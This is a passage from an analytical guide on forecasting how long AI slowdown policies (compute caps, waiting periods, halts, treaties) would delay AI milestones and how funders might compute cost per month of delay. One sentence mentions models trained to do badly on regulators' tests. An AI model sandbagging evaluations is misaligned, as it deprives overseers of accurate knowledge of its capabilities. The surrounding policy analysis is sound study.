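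The nine-month rule leads to faster progress than fixed compute shares at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. This is because a nine-month-old model is nearly as useful as the latest when models improve slowly, but far out of date in a rapid takeoff. The AI Futures Project considers a slowdown more valuable late in the takeoff, when the risks are greater and smarter AI systems can help with safety research, which favours the nine-month rule.

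In their November comparison, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) distinguish a lag, which requires companies to use older models for research, from a freeze, which permanently limits how capable those models can be. They find compute caps about as good as lags or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows progress immediately and a lag helps more in the long run.

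At the invented company, a cap that slowed all research by a fifth would delay models 2 to 6 by 1, 1.8, 2.3, 2.5 and 2.6 months, respectively. The two-month wait would delay model 6 by 2.7 months but wouldn't delay model 2 at all. With a freeze at the level of model 2, models 2 and 3 would arrive on time, but model 6 would be 5.5 months late, and the delay would keep growing. A funder would therefore prefer the cap if they chose an early milestone and the freeze if they chose a late one.

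Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on compute for capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They call this estimate rough, but a related result can be used to check it. The standard version of the model handles large compute cuts badly because it multiplies all the training compute a company has ever used by its latest software efficiency, as though new algorithms improved models trained years ago. In simulations that correct this, cutting a company's research compute to a tenth slows its progress by a factor of about six, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

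Larsen and Dean's illustrative company spends 64% of its compute on capability research, so a 15% cap would be a 4.3-fold cut. If smaller cuts follow the same pattern, the slowdown is

4.3^(log 6 ÷ log 10) = 4.3^0.78 ≈ 3.1 times.

Work that would have taken *T* months then takes 3.1 × *T* months, a delay of 2.1 × *T*. The delay is one year only if the intelligence explosion is about six months away when the cap begins. That timing is consistent with the forecast by Lifland and colleagues that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. If the remaining work would have taken two years, the same cap, kept in place throughout, would delay it by more than four years.

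A rule that only increases safety research might not delay anything. Using an economic model of an AI company during a takeoff, Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that taking compute for safety from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, while taking it from capability research delays them. The AI Futures Project's proposal therefore needs its 70% share for customers, since otherwise a company could meet the safety requirement by serving fewer customers. Gan also finds that safety research using compute taken from customers could reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, nearly as much as the best rule he tested that also cut capability research. A funder who ranked measures by months of delay would give no credit to a rule that took compute only from customers.

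### If compute is the bottleneck

The AI Futures Model allows AI labour to speed up research even when compute stops growing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that AI labour can't do this. The paper tries to explain why the "time horizon" of AI agents doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The time horizon is the length of the software tasks that agents complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people.

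In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithms improve only through experiments, which need compute, and they become harder to improve over time. Both the time horizon and research compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. For both to be true, a given percentage increase in compute must always lengthen the time horizon by a fixed percentage, so that

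growth rate of the time horizon = *c* × growth rate of research compute,

where *c* is a constant. A rule that halved the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of the time horizon. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model, the reduction is still about 45%.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the fixed percentage on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. A single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its training compute. The relationship flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers don't regard two families as decisive.

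In this model, slower compute growth can delay AI milestones by several years. OpenAI's projections showed its compute growing more slowly from about 2028. On that path, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% reliability seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins. If the flattening is real, the delays are even longer, rising from two years to seven for week-long tasks at 50% reliability.

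The model excludes a software-only takeoff by assumption, and Whitfill and colleagues say that it holds only until one begins. METR's November report is evidence that one may be near. It found Anthropic progressing about twice as fast as in the past and attributed some 80% of the acceleration to AI. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. He uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

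software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

If compute stays the same, ten times as much labour makes progress only 3.5 times as fast. When Tadepalli accounts for the likely growth in Anthropic's research compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. He concludes that this favours rules that restrict research compute. That conclusion is somewhat uncertain, because if Anthropic bought the compute to keep up with its AI researchers, a rule that held back those researchers would also weaken its reason to buy more.

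The choice between the two kinds of model can reverse the ranking of two measures. Suppose the milestone is model 6, which is 10.5 months away without any rule, and compute would otherwise double every year. One measure halves the growth rate of compute, and the other is the two-month wait. The table's figure of 0.8 months is somewhat too low because the table uses Tadepalli's exponent of 0.45 for the software-only takeoff and leaves out the direct effect of smaller training runs.

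| Measure | Delay if compute is the bottleneck | Delay in a software-only takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the growth of compute | 10.5 months | 0.8 months |
| Two-month wait | 0 | 2.7 months |

Slowing the growth of compute causes little delay if takeoff lasts less than a year. The waiting period causes no delay if compute is the bottleneck, because AI labour makes no difference in that case. If the funder thinks there is a 15% chance that compute is the bottleneck, the two measures have about the same expected delay. At any higher probability, she should expect more delay from slowing the growth of compute.

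A cap on the share of compute is less sensitive to this choice because it takes away compute that the company already has. In the compute-bottleneck model, a company that has to cut its compute 4.3-fold falls behind by roughly the time its compute takes to grow by the same factor. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, so the delay is again about one year. The match with Larsen and Dean's estimate is partly luck, since the 64% starting share is only an illustration. Still, the match suggests that a funder who can't decide between the models should be more confident in the effect of a cap than in that of a waiting period.

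### How the baseline date changes the answer

Jurkovic's median for superintelligence without a slowdown is about early 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates for AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

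The institute's milestone is the easier one, since any superintelligence would meet it, so the different milestones can't explain the gap. Timing explains some of the gap, because the institute polled its panel in April and May, while Jurkovic relies mainly on METR's report from November. The rest is disagreement over whether AI will soon drive its own development.

Other baselines from this year range from early 2027 to late 2032. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a simplified version of the AI Futures Model with deliberately conservative assumptions. Its median for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032, but the forecast dates from February, before METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled. In November, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when AI research will be fully automated.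 When they kept only the simulated runs that matched METR's findings, the median was February 2027. A straight-line projection of AI's research taste gave July or September 2027, and a projection of the speed-up reported by staff at AI companies gave mid-2028.

Baseline forecasts also change quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. This shift of about a year and a half is many times the estimated delay from a waiting period.

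If a rule slows progress by a constant factor, the delay is proportional to the work remaining when the rule begins. The next table applies this to a hypothetical rule that cuts progress to a third of its previous speed from 1 July 2027. It uses each forecast date as the baseline for the funder's milestone, although the forecasters were predicting different milestones.

| Baseline date | Time left on 1 July 2027 | Delay if the rule is permanent | Delay if the rule ends after two years |
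|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | none | 0 | 0 |
| December 2027 | 5 months | 10 months | 10 months |
| March 2028 | 8 months | 16 months | 16 months |
| December 2032 | 65 months | almost 11 years | 16 months |
| July 2047 | 20 years | 40 years | 16 months |

A forecaster who expects slow progress will predict an enormous delay from a permanent rule. Few people would expect a statute to survive for 60 years, so most of that delay is unlikely to happen. A two-year rule can delay the company by at most 16 months, because the company still does eight months' worth of work in that time. These figures leave out any catch-up afterwards. The funder therefore needs to estimate both how long the rule will remain in force and how much it slows progress.

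By contrast, forecasters with early baseline dates usually expect AI to do much of the research, so they will predict a longer delay from a waiting period than forecasters who expect decades of gradual human progress. But if the milestone arrives before the law takes effect, the waiting period causes no delay. The expected delay is greatest for forecasters who expect a fast takeoff to start soon after the law takes effect.

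### Asking people for a delay

Few people can say with any confidence how many months a law would delay AI. In the question set, forecasters instead give the dates by which they think the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached, both with and without the law. Any error in a forecaster's baseline affects both sets of dates, so much of it cancels out when she subtracts one set from the other.

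The subtraction can still go wrong. Suppose a forecaster thinks three futures are equally likely.

| Future | Milestone without the statute | Milestone with the statute | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| Moderate progress | 20 months | 22 months | 2 months |
| Slow progress | 60 months | 60 months | 0 |

The median delay is 2 months, but the median date moves from 20 months to 24, a difference of 4 months. The two figures differ because the statute slows the fast takeoff so much that it finishes after the moderate future. The mean date moves from 30.7 months to 35.3, and that difference of 4.7 months does equal the mean of the three delays.

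Treating the two distributions as independent is a worse mistake. A program that drew one date at random from each column and subtracted them would sometimes pair slow progress without the statute with a fast takeoff under it. In two of the nine possible pairs, the statute would seem to bring the milestone forward by about three years. A funder who relied on the program would report a 22% chance that the statute backfires, even though the forecaster believes no such thing.

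To avoid this, the interviewer can ask about each future in turn: "Suppose that without the statute the milestone would arrive in September 2027. How much later would it arrive with the statute?" She then repeats the question for the forecaster's median date and her late date. If the answers are 5, 3 and 1 months, a common shortcut gives the early and late cases weights of 30% each and the median case 40%:

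0.3 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 3 months.

The shortcut gives too low an estimate if there is a small chance of a very long delay beyond the 90% date, so the interviewer should ask about that separately. She also needs a rule for futures in which the milestone never arrives, since a distribution that includes "never" has no mean. She could count every date after 2060, including "never", as the end of 2060, both with and without the statute. The year 2060 is arbitrary, but the funder can use it for every proposal and then try another year to see whether the ranking changes.

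### Combining people and models

A simulation applies its assumptions consistently, but human forecasters can allow for factors its builders left out. However, forecasters rarely work out how a delay accumulates over several generations of AI models. A funder who wants to use both should collect the forecasters' estimates before showing them any simulation's output, then let them revise. She should also ask whether they have already read the published results. A panel that answers "two months" because it has read Lifland's essay adds almost no new evidence, and averaging its answer with the simulation's would count the simulation twice.

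The modellers should run the simulation with each forecaster's own assumptions about takeoff speed and baseline date, because two people may agree on a rule's effect and differ only in how fast they expect AI to improve. If a forecaster's direct estimate is still far from the simulation's result under her assumptions, she should explain what the model omits or change her estimate.

The funder then gives each approach a weight. Suppose she is estimating the enforced delay from the 60-day wait and gives 50% to the AI Futures Model, 20% to the view that compute is the bottleneck, and 30% to the panel's own estimate of 3 months. For the full automation of AI research, the calculation is

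0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.9 months.

The 2-month figure is a published median used in place of a mean, so the total is probably a little low. The weights are judgements, and she should show how the answer changes with them. If she gave the compute-bottleneck view 50% and the AI Futures Model 20%, and kept the panel at 30%, the estimated delay would fall to 1.3 months.

The first worked example in the comparison of campaigns assumed a delay of four months when the law succeeds, which is close to the modelled delay to superintelligence. The question set uses an earlier milestone, when AI does research as well as the best human team. The blended estimate of the delay to that milestone is only about half as long, and using it would roughly double the campaign's cost per month of delay.

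## Adjusting the delay for catch-up, evasion and rival developers

To get from the enforced delay to the net delay, a forecaster has to allow for catch-up growth, evasion and rival developers. She can't subtract these losses one after another, because the net delay depends on when the first developer anywhere reaches the milestone. Suppose that under a halt, compliant companies would reach it five months after the baseline date, a cheating company three months after, and a foreign rival eight months after. The net delay would be three months, the shortest of the three.

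A forecaster should find the shortest delay among developers in each possible future, then average those delays. Suppose companies that comply with the pause are certain to be six months late, and a rival is equally likely to arrive two or twelve months after the baseline date. The net delay is two months in one future and six in the other, so the expected delay is four months. Averaging each developer's delay first would wrongly suggest that the rival has no effect, because its average delay is seven months.

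### Catch-up once the rule ends

During a halt on training, companies can keep buying chips and their researchers can keep collecting ideas. If they use everything they have saved as soon as the halt ends, progress jumps and part of the delay disappears. The stockpile is called a compute overhang, and the jump is called catch-up growth.

According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, catch-up growth requires that the rule end suddenly or that companies evade it, and that companies can get back to roughly where they would have been without it. If companies always caught up completely, a temporary halt would not delay milestones well beyond it. If they only resumed progress at their old speed, a one-year halt would delay every later milestone by a year. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere between these two cases but doesn't know where.

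One way to put a number on it comes from Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*. His model covers the period from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which takes 18 months at full speed. Compute doubles every six months whether or not companies may use it for research, and four times the research compute makes research twice as fast. A company that halts for a year at the start therefore resumes with four times the compute. It does the remaining work in 11.2 months instead of 18 and finishes in month 23.2, so the net delay is only 5.2 months. For a halt of *d* months, the model implies a net delay of

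*d* + 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 ÷ 2^(*d*/12)) − 18 months.

A two-year halt gives a delay of 12.5 months and a three-year halt gives 21.6 months. Longer halts keep a larger share of their length as delay because catch-up can save at most the 18 months that the work would have taken.

The result depends on how the halt ends and on what happens to the chip supply during it. The next table shows the results of Gan's equations for four versions of the one-year halt.

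| Compute during and after the halt | Net delay |
|---|---|
| Doubles every six months, and the company may use all of it at once | 5.2 months |
| Doubles every six months, but research compute restarts at its old level and may only double every three months until it catches up | 7.4 months |
| Doubles only once during the halt, and the company may use all of it at once | 8.4 months |
| Does not grow during the halt | 12 months |

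Lifting the rule gradually saves about two months in this example. AI Impacts recommends a slowly rising ceiling rather than one that expires, but even a carefully designed rule can end abruptly if a court strikes it down or a foreign breakthrough frightens the government into repealing it. The funder should therefore ask forecasters how likely a sudden end is and weight the first two rows accordingly.

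Companies would probably recover only part of the lost time. They learn from each training run how to do the next one, so a company that skipped a generation of models would probably waste some of its new compute. A halt would also reduce the revenue, investment and talented staff that better models attract. In the compute-bottleneck model of Whitfill and colleagues, a company that couldn't run experiments would develop few new algorithms to use after the halt. However, a rule that lets companies keep selling AI would protect their revenue, which would help them pay for the chips they need to catch up.

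Catch-up matters less for a waiting period, because the company uses its research compute throughout. At the invented company in the previous section, a two-month wait made model 6 late by 2.7 months. If the law lapsed when the company finished model 4, the company would start using that model immediately, and models 5 and 6 would each be 1.2 months late. The delay would stop growing, but the company would not recover the lost time.

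### Evasion

A company can evade a rule by training models on hidden chips, disguising capability research as other work, or moving the work abroad. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that hidden compute defeats almost any limit on research inputs, even one that doesn't mention compute. For example, a company could obey a waiting period in its main data centres while using its newest model for research in an uninspected one.

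Larsen and Dean describe how the disclosures he proposes would work. The company logs every job on its chips, classifies each one as capability research or not, and publishes the totals for an independent auditor to check. Larsen and Dean would count a job as capability research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety, which leaves companies less room to relabel capability research as safety work.

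Small amounts of hidden compute shorten the delay considerably. The table shows this effect under the 15% cap on capability research, for a company that was six months from the milestone and had been spending 64% of its compute on that research. It uses the same relationship between compute and speed as the earlier estimate for this cap.

| Hidden research, as a share of all the company's compute | True research share | Slowdown | Delay |
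|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 3.1 times | 12.6 months |
| 5% | 20% | 2.5 times | 8.9 months |
| 10% | 25% | 2.1 times | 6.5 months |
| 20% | 35% | 1.6 times | 3.6 months |

A company that reports 90% of its compute honestly avoids about half the delay. Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure lists 7% of compute as idle, including spare machines and racks not yet in service. If the company secretly used those chips for research, the delay would fall to 7.8 months. A forecaster can estimate evasion by asking auditors what share of its compute a company could hide from them for a year.

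The expected delay also depends on the number of companies. If five companies are close to the frontier and each independently has a 90% chance of obeying, the chance that all five obey is only 59%. If a single cheat would bring the milestone to within a month of the baseline date, the expected delay falls from 12.6 months to just under 8. The companies' decisions are probably correlated, because weak auditing would give all five a reason to cheat at the same time. Correlation makes it more likely that all five obey, though the chance can't exceed 90%.

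Relabelling can involve outsiders. The AI Futures Project warns that a company could sell computing time to a second firm, which would use it to generate training data for the seller. The group would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data. If a rule tightened as models improved, companies might also train their models to do badly on the regulator's tests, though the group thinks auditors could probably detect this.

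A rule that relies on outside assessors can fail without any deception. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe. Approval would rest on contested judgements made under heavy pressure to continue, and he expects companies to carry on dangerously with official approval. A forecaster should count undeserved approvals as evasion, since they also shorten the delay.

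It is harder to estimate how easily companies could move abroad. AI Impacts thinks very strict American rules could make leading companies try to leave, but doesn't know whether they would succeed. An international agreement would leave them fewer places to go, but it would still have to deal with what the AI Futures Project calls "dark compute", chips that no inspector monitors. A ceiling on training compute also becomes harder to enforce as the world's stock of chips grows, because more people have enough compute to exceed it.

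### Rivals outside the rule

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months, according to an index by the research group Epoch AI. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that a funder needs to know how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate what Chinese companies achieve with their own compute, talent and data from what those companies get from the United States, including smuggled chips, stolen secrets and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one).

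Slowing American companies would reduce that second part. This is why the AI Futures Project estimates that catching up would take a year, even though it puts the present lead at 4 to 8 months.

Gan's model shows how this works. The follower advances through its own research and by copying, which closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. As the follower approaches a halted leader, there is less left to copy and it slows down. In a simplified version with constant research speeds,

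catch-up time ÷ present lead = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*,

where *u* is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research when the leader halts. If *u* is 3.9, the ratio is 2, and a six-month lead lasts for a year.

A unilateral American halt could therefore last 12 months before the follower overtook the United States. Gan took both the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, so this figure doesn't independently support the group's estimate. His own calculation is that, for the follower to catch up in a year, copying must supply 94% of its progress if the lead is four months, 80% if it is six, and 58% if it is eight.

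A follower can overtake a halted leader and still not have built Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The last column of the next table extends Gan's calculation to a follower that continues alone until it reaches that milestone. This gives the longest delay that a halt by the US alone could cause, however long the halt lasted.

| Follower's initial progress from copying | Follower's own research speed, compared with the leader's | Time to catch a halted leader | Longest possible delay |
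|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months | 30 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months | 19 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months | 13 months |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 months | 6 months |
| 0% | 1.00 | 4.4 months | 2 months |

A funder who wants to know what an American halt would achieve should therefore ask forecasters how fast Chinese companies would progress if they had nobody to copy.

Security measures can slow rivals' catch-up somewhat. In Gan's model, halving the rate of copying extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter extends it to 13.5. Tilmanr and Schaeffer consider distillation the most promising target because it probably helps Chinese companies a great deal and is relatively easy to prevent. The AI Futures Project says that American companies can't yet keep out a foreign state's spies, so if they sprinted to superhuman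 AI, China might steal it almost immediately. If companies improved their security while they slowed down, the United States' lead might even grow.

### Whether the American compute advantage is enough

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States' nine-to-one advantage in compute over China is large enough to let it slow down. He estimates that one leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart and could do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could therefore match the Chinese company's research with 29% of its own compute (1 ÷ 3.5) and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers.

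This gives a rough limit on how strict a lasting American rule can be. An American company could cut the share of its compute devoted to capability research from 64% to about 18% (64 ÷ 3.5) and still keep pace with a Chinese company that used 64%. A 15% cap would be slightly too strict. It would be safe while the American company was ahead, but once the company lost its lead, it would do research about 10% more slowly than its rival.

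Other analysts doubt that national compute totals are decisive. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that China only needs to concentrate enough compute in one company to match the best American models. It judged that China had enough chips for training runs on the scale of xAI's cluster of about 100,000 chips. Parrack himself considers the objection that China might pool its compute when the United States can't. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute last year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, but that companies with little compute can partly compensate by using it more efficiently.

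The American advantage also depends on policy. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of compute capacity at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in restricting Chinese competitors, describes a scenario for 2028 in which Chinese developers catch up because the United States failed to close loopholes in their access to compute. Vagle's *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (2026) argues instead that people who fear China will win the race misread Beijing's capabilities.

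Parrack's numbers are hard to reconcile with the estimate of a one-year catch-up. With a six-month lead, that estimate implies that the follower's own research is equivalent to what the leader could do with 1.7% of its compute, whereas Parrack's ratio implies about 29%. At his ratio, the follower's research speed is 0.53 of the leader's (1 ÷ 1.9), between the third and fourth rows of the table above. The follower would then catch a halted leader in six to eight months, and an American halt of any length could delay the milestone by at most 6 to 13 months. Parrack may well be right that the United States has room to slow down, but his own figures suggest that the slowdown would be short if China didn't join.

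He also suggests that pacing might not slow the United States down. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might have avoided these losses. This is a good national-security argument for pacing, but a campaign whose only aim is delay would gain nothing if pacing caused none. The forecaster should allow for this possibility in the bands for no change and for an earlier milestone.

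### How long a mutual pause can hold

If both countries pause and comply, neither overtakes the other. The danger is that one of them advances in secret, which Gan finds becomes more tempting as the pause goes on. Compute keeps growing, so a secret programme that starts later needs less time to catch up with the paused leader and leaves inspectors less time to detect it. Catching up takes 12 months if the programme begins at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it begins a year in, and 5.7 months if it begins after two years.

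In his main example, each country values a kept agreement at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and a successful secret advance at 3.2. A country caught cheating ends up in the race. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if the chance of getting caught in time is at least

(3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) = 32%.

The less time inspectors have, the more intensive and expensive the monitoring must be to reach 32%. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it won't pay more than that for monitoring. At Gan's assumed prices, both countries will pay for enough monitoring only while a secret programme would need at least 6.9 months to catch up, which is the case until month 18.9.

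| Change to the example | Last month in which both would still cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspectors also verify that both countries do equal safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

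Gan chose the values and the monitoring costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. When he replaces the assumed risks of catastrophe with those from his own simulation, the countries would cooperate only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Racing also remains a stable outcome throughout, so an agreement is possible but not assured even in those months. With a 32% chance of detection, a secret programme would have a 68% chance of succeeding. Still, the mechanism is a serious problem for the plan in *AI 2040*, which includes a five-year pause from 2035. Such a pause would need cheaper monitoring, limits on new chips or some other way to stop the catch-up time from shrinking.

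A forecaster can combine the risk of early collapse with catch-up growth. Suppose a treaty sets a 36-month pause, and she thinks it equally likely to last the full term or to collapse after 19 months. If chips pile up throughout the pause and companies then use them all at once, the net delays are 21.6 and 9.2 months. The expected delay is 15.4 months, less than half the planned length. The AI Futures Project calls such a stockpile "dry tinder" and in *AI 2040* proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with it.

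### The most important correction for each proposal

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it is a blunder to halt AI progress and resume later in a worse position, but that choosing a speed and adjusting it is different. The calculations above partly support him, because a halt loses more of its delay to catch-up than a waiting period does. But gradual rules have their own weaknesses, and which correction most deserves research depends on the proposal.

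| Proposal | Most important correction | Why |
|---|---|---|
| One company stops alone | Rivals | The next company may be only weeks or months behind |
| US halt of up to a year | Catch-up | Companies may resume with several times as many chips, which in Gan's model cuts a 12-month delay to 5.2 months |
| US halt of several years | Rivals | A foreign developer eventually reaches the milestone alone |
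| Minimum compute shares or a research cap | Evasion | Hiding a tenth of a company's compute can halve the delay |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Evasion | The delay is shorter than the US lead and leaves few unused chips, but one company with hidden compute can escape it |
| Waiting period of nine months | Rivals | It slows companies most late in the takeoff, when an unrestricted follower can draw close |
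| Maximum risk level | Evasion | Westover expects assessors to approve dangerous models under pressure |
| Limits that companies agree among themselves | Rivals | Companies that don't sign can carry on |
| International halt with strict limits on chips | Evasion | Secret data centres are the main remaining route to the milestone |
| International slowdown in which chips keep accumulating | Catch-up | A collapse would release years of unused compute at once |

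## Computing and comparing the cost per month of delay

No forecasting system appears to have published a ranking of pause proposals by both their chance of adoption under a given budget and the delay they would cause. The 2023 workshop that Aldred describes compared policies without setting budgets, and Jurkovic used his own judgement to choose his shortlist of company advocacy, California and Congress. The closest published exercise is FutureSearch's forecasts for 18 organisations, which estimate what a donation would change but not how much it would delay AI.

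That exercise covered 54 scenarios (three funding levels for each organisation) and cost $57. Each forecast was the probability that, by the end of 2028, a named outside actor would take a costly, documented action because of the organisation's new work. FutureSearch ranked the organisations by how much the full donation raised this probability compared with no donation, and warned that the ranking does not show which groups are worthiest. Dividing the full donation by the increase in probability produces a different ranking.

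| Organisation | Outcome | Full sum | Gain | Cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians listed on its statements | $1 million | 31 points | $32,000 |
| Evitable | Two politicians or civil-society groups join or cite its campaigns | $1.49 million | 26 points | $57,000 |
| GPAI Policy Lab | An outside body uses or cites its method of proving how a model was trained | $2.47 million | 16 points | $154,000 |
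| AI Futures Project | Two official uses of its new materials | $456,000 | 9 points | $51,000 |
| PauseAI US | Ten members of Congress sign its letter | $450,000 | 8 points | $56,000 |

Neither order ranks the groups by delay, because a signature and a citation are different achievements. The numbers also depend on how strictly each outcome is defined. According to FutureSearch's published reasons for its forecasts, official uses of *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* would not count for the AI Futures Project because both came out before the cut-off date. PauseAI US needs all ten signatures on one document.

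To convert the PauseAI US forecast into a cost per month, a funder needs to know how much ten signatures would raise the chance of a 60-day waiting period. Suppose they raise it by two percentage points, and the waiting period causes a net delay of two months. The $450,000 then buys an expected delay of 0.08 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.0032 months, at about $140 million per month. If the signatures raise the chance by only 0.2 points, a month costs $1.4 billion. Nobody has published a forecast of how much the signatures would raise that chance. Alexander thinks that if automated systems could forecast AI progress, AI safety funders would quickly start using their forecasts in grantmaking.

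### The formula

For a campaign with budget *B*,

cost per month of delay = *B* ÷ Σ (*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*) × *dᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the probability of outcome *i* with the budget, *qᵢ* is its probability without the budget, and *dᵢ* is the net delay in that outcome. The symbol Σ means that the forecaster adds up the results for all the outcomes. The outcomes must cover every possibility, including failure, and must not overlap.

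The formula reduces to *B* ÷ (uplift × delay) if a failed campaign changes nothing and the money affects only whether the measure takes effect, not how well it works. "Delay" then means the average net delay if the measure takes effect.

The $900,000 waiting-period campaign in the earlier example met both conditions. It raised the chance of the law from 10% to 15%, and a month cost $10 million. Now suppose the campaign also persuades Congress to pay for auditors, which cuts the chance of evasion from 40% to 30% and raises the chance of a four-month delay from 50% to 60%. The overall chance of a four-month delay rises from 5% to 9%. The chance that the law backfires and brings AI forward by two months rises from 1% to 1.5%. The campaign's expected delay is

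(0.09 − 0.05) × 4 + (0.015 − 0.01) × (−2) = 0.15 months,

and a month costs $6 million. The short formula would have missed the value of the auditors.

### Three campaigns with $10 million each

The figures in this comparison are invented. A funder has $10 million and three campaigns to choose from.

| Campaign | Uplift | Net delay if adopted | Expected delay | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
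| Waiting period inside companies | 6 points | 2.5 months | 0.15 months | $67 million |
| Law that caps research compute | 1 point | 12 months | 0.12 months | $83 million |
| International treaty | 0.1 point | 80 months | 0.08 months | $125 million |

The first delay is close to the estimates by Lifland and by Gould and Bostock, and the second matches Larsen and Dean's rough figure for a 15% compute cap, but no similar estimates support the uplifts.

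That is a serious problem for the treaty. If its uplift is 0.2 percentage points instead of 0.1, its expected delay is 0.16 months and its cost falls to $62.5 million per month of delay, which moves it from last place to first. To learn from past results whether a forecaster can tell 0.1% from 0.2%, a funder would need thousands of similar questions with known outcomes, and there will never be that many treaties to halt AI.

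The funder can instead work out the uplift at which her choice changes. The treaty overtakes the compute law at 0.15 percentage points and the waiting period at about 0.19, or one chance in 530. The forecasters may still disagree, but she can then ask them the question that decides the grant, which is whether $10 million has a better or worse chance than that of securing a treaty that would not otherwise happen.

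### Adding a backfire

Any of these campaigns could bring advanced AI forward. Companies might rush to finish training before a law takes effect, or a government might conclude from talk of a treaty that its rivals are close to superintelligence. Suppose a backfire brings the milestone forward by three months, and the campaigns raise the probability of a backfire by one, two and one percentage points, respectively.

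| Campaign | Expected delay without backfire | Loss from backfire | Expected delay | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | 0.15 months | 0.03 months | 0.12 months | $83 million |
| Compute law | 0.12 months | 0.06 months | 0.06 months | $167 million |
| Treaty | 0.08 months | 0.03 months | 0.05 months | $200 million |

Accounting for a small chance of a modest backfire doubles the compute law's estimated cost per month of delay, because the campaigns rarely succeed and the expected delay it offsets is also small.

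If the treaty campaign added three points to the chance of a backfire, its expected delay would be −0.01 months, and the formula would give a meaningless −$1 billion per month. A campaign that did ten times as much harm would get −$100 million per month and could rank higher in a sorted list. When the expected delay is zero or negative, the funder should report the delay and omit the ratio.

### Simulating the ranges

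Forecasters are rarely sure of a single uplift or delay, but a simulation lets them use ranges instead. It draws an uplift and a delay at random from the ranges, multiplies them, repeats this thousands of times and averages the results. For a small version you can do by hand, suppose the treaty campaign's uplift is equally likely to be 0.02, 0.05 or 0.23 points, and the treaty's delay is equally likely to be 10, 30 or 200 months. The averages are still 0.1 points and 80 months. The table gives the expected delay, in months, for each combination.

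| Uplift | 10-month delay | 30-month delay | 200-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 points | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.040 |
| 0.05 points | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.100 |
| 0.23 points | 0.023 | 0.069 | 0.460 |

The mean of the nine results is 0.08 months, which gives a cost of $125 million per month of delay, as before. The median is 0.023 months, which gives $435 million. Nearly two-thirds of the campaign's expected delay comes from the bottom right-hand cell, but the median would be the same whether that cell were 0.1 or 10 months.

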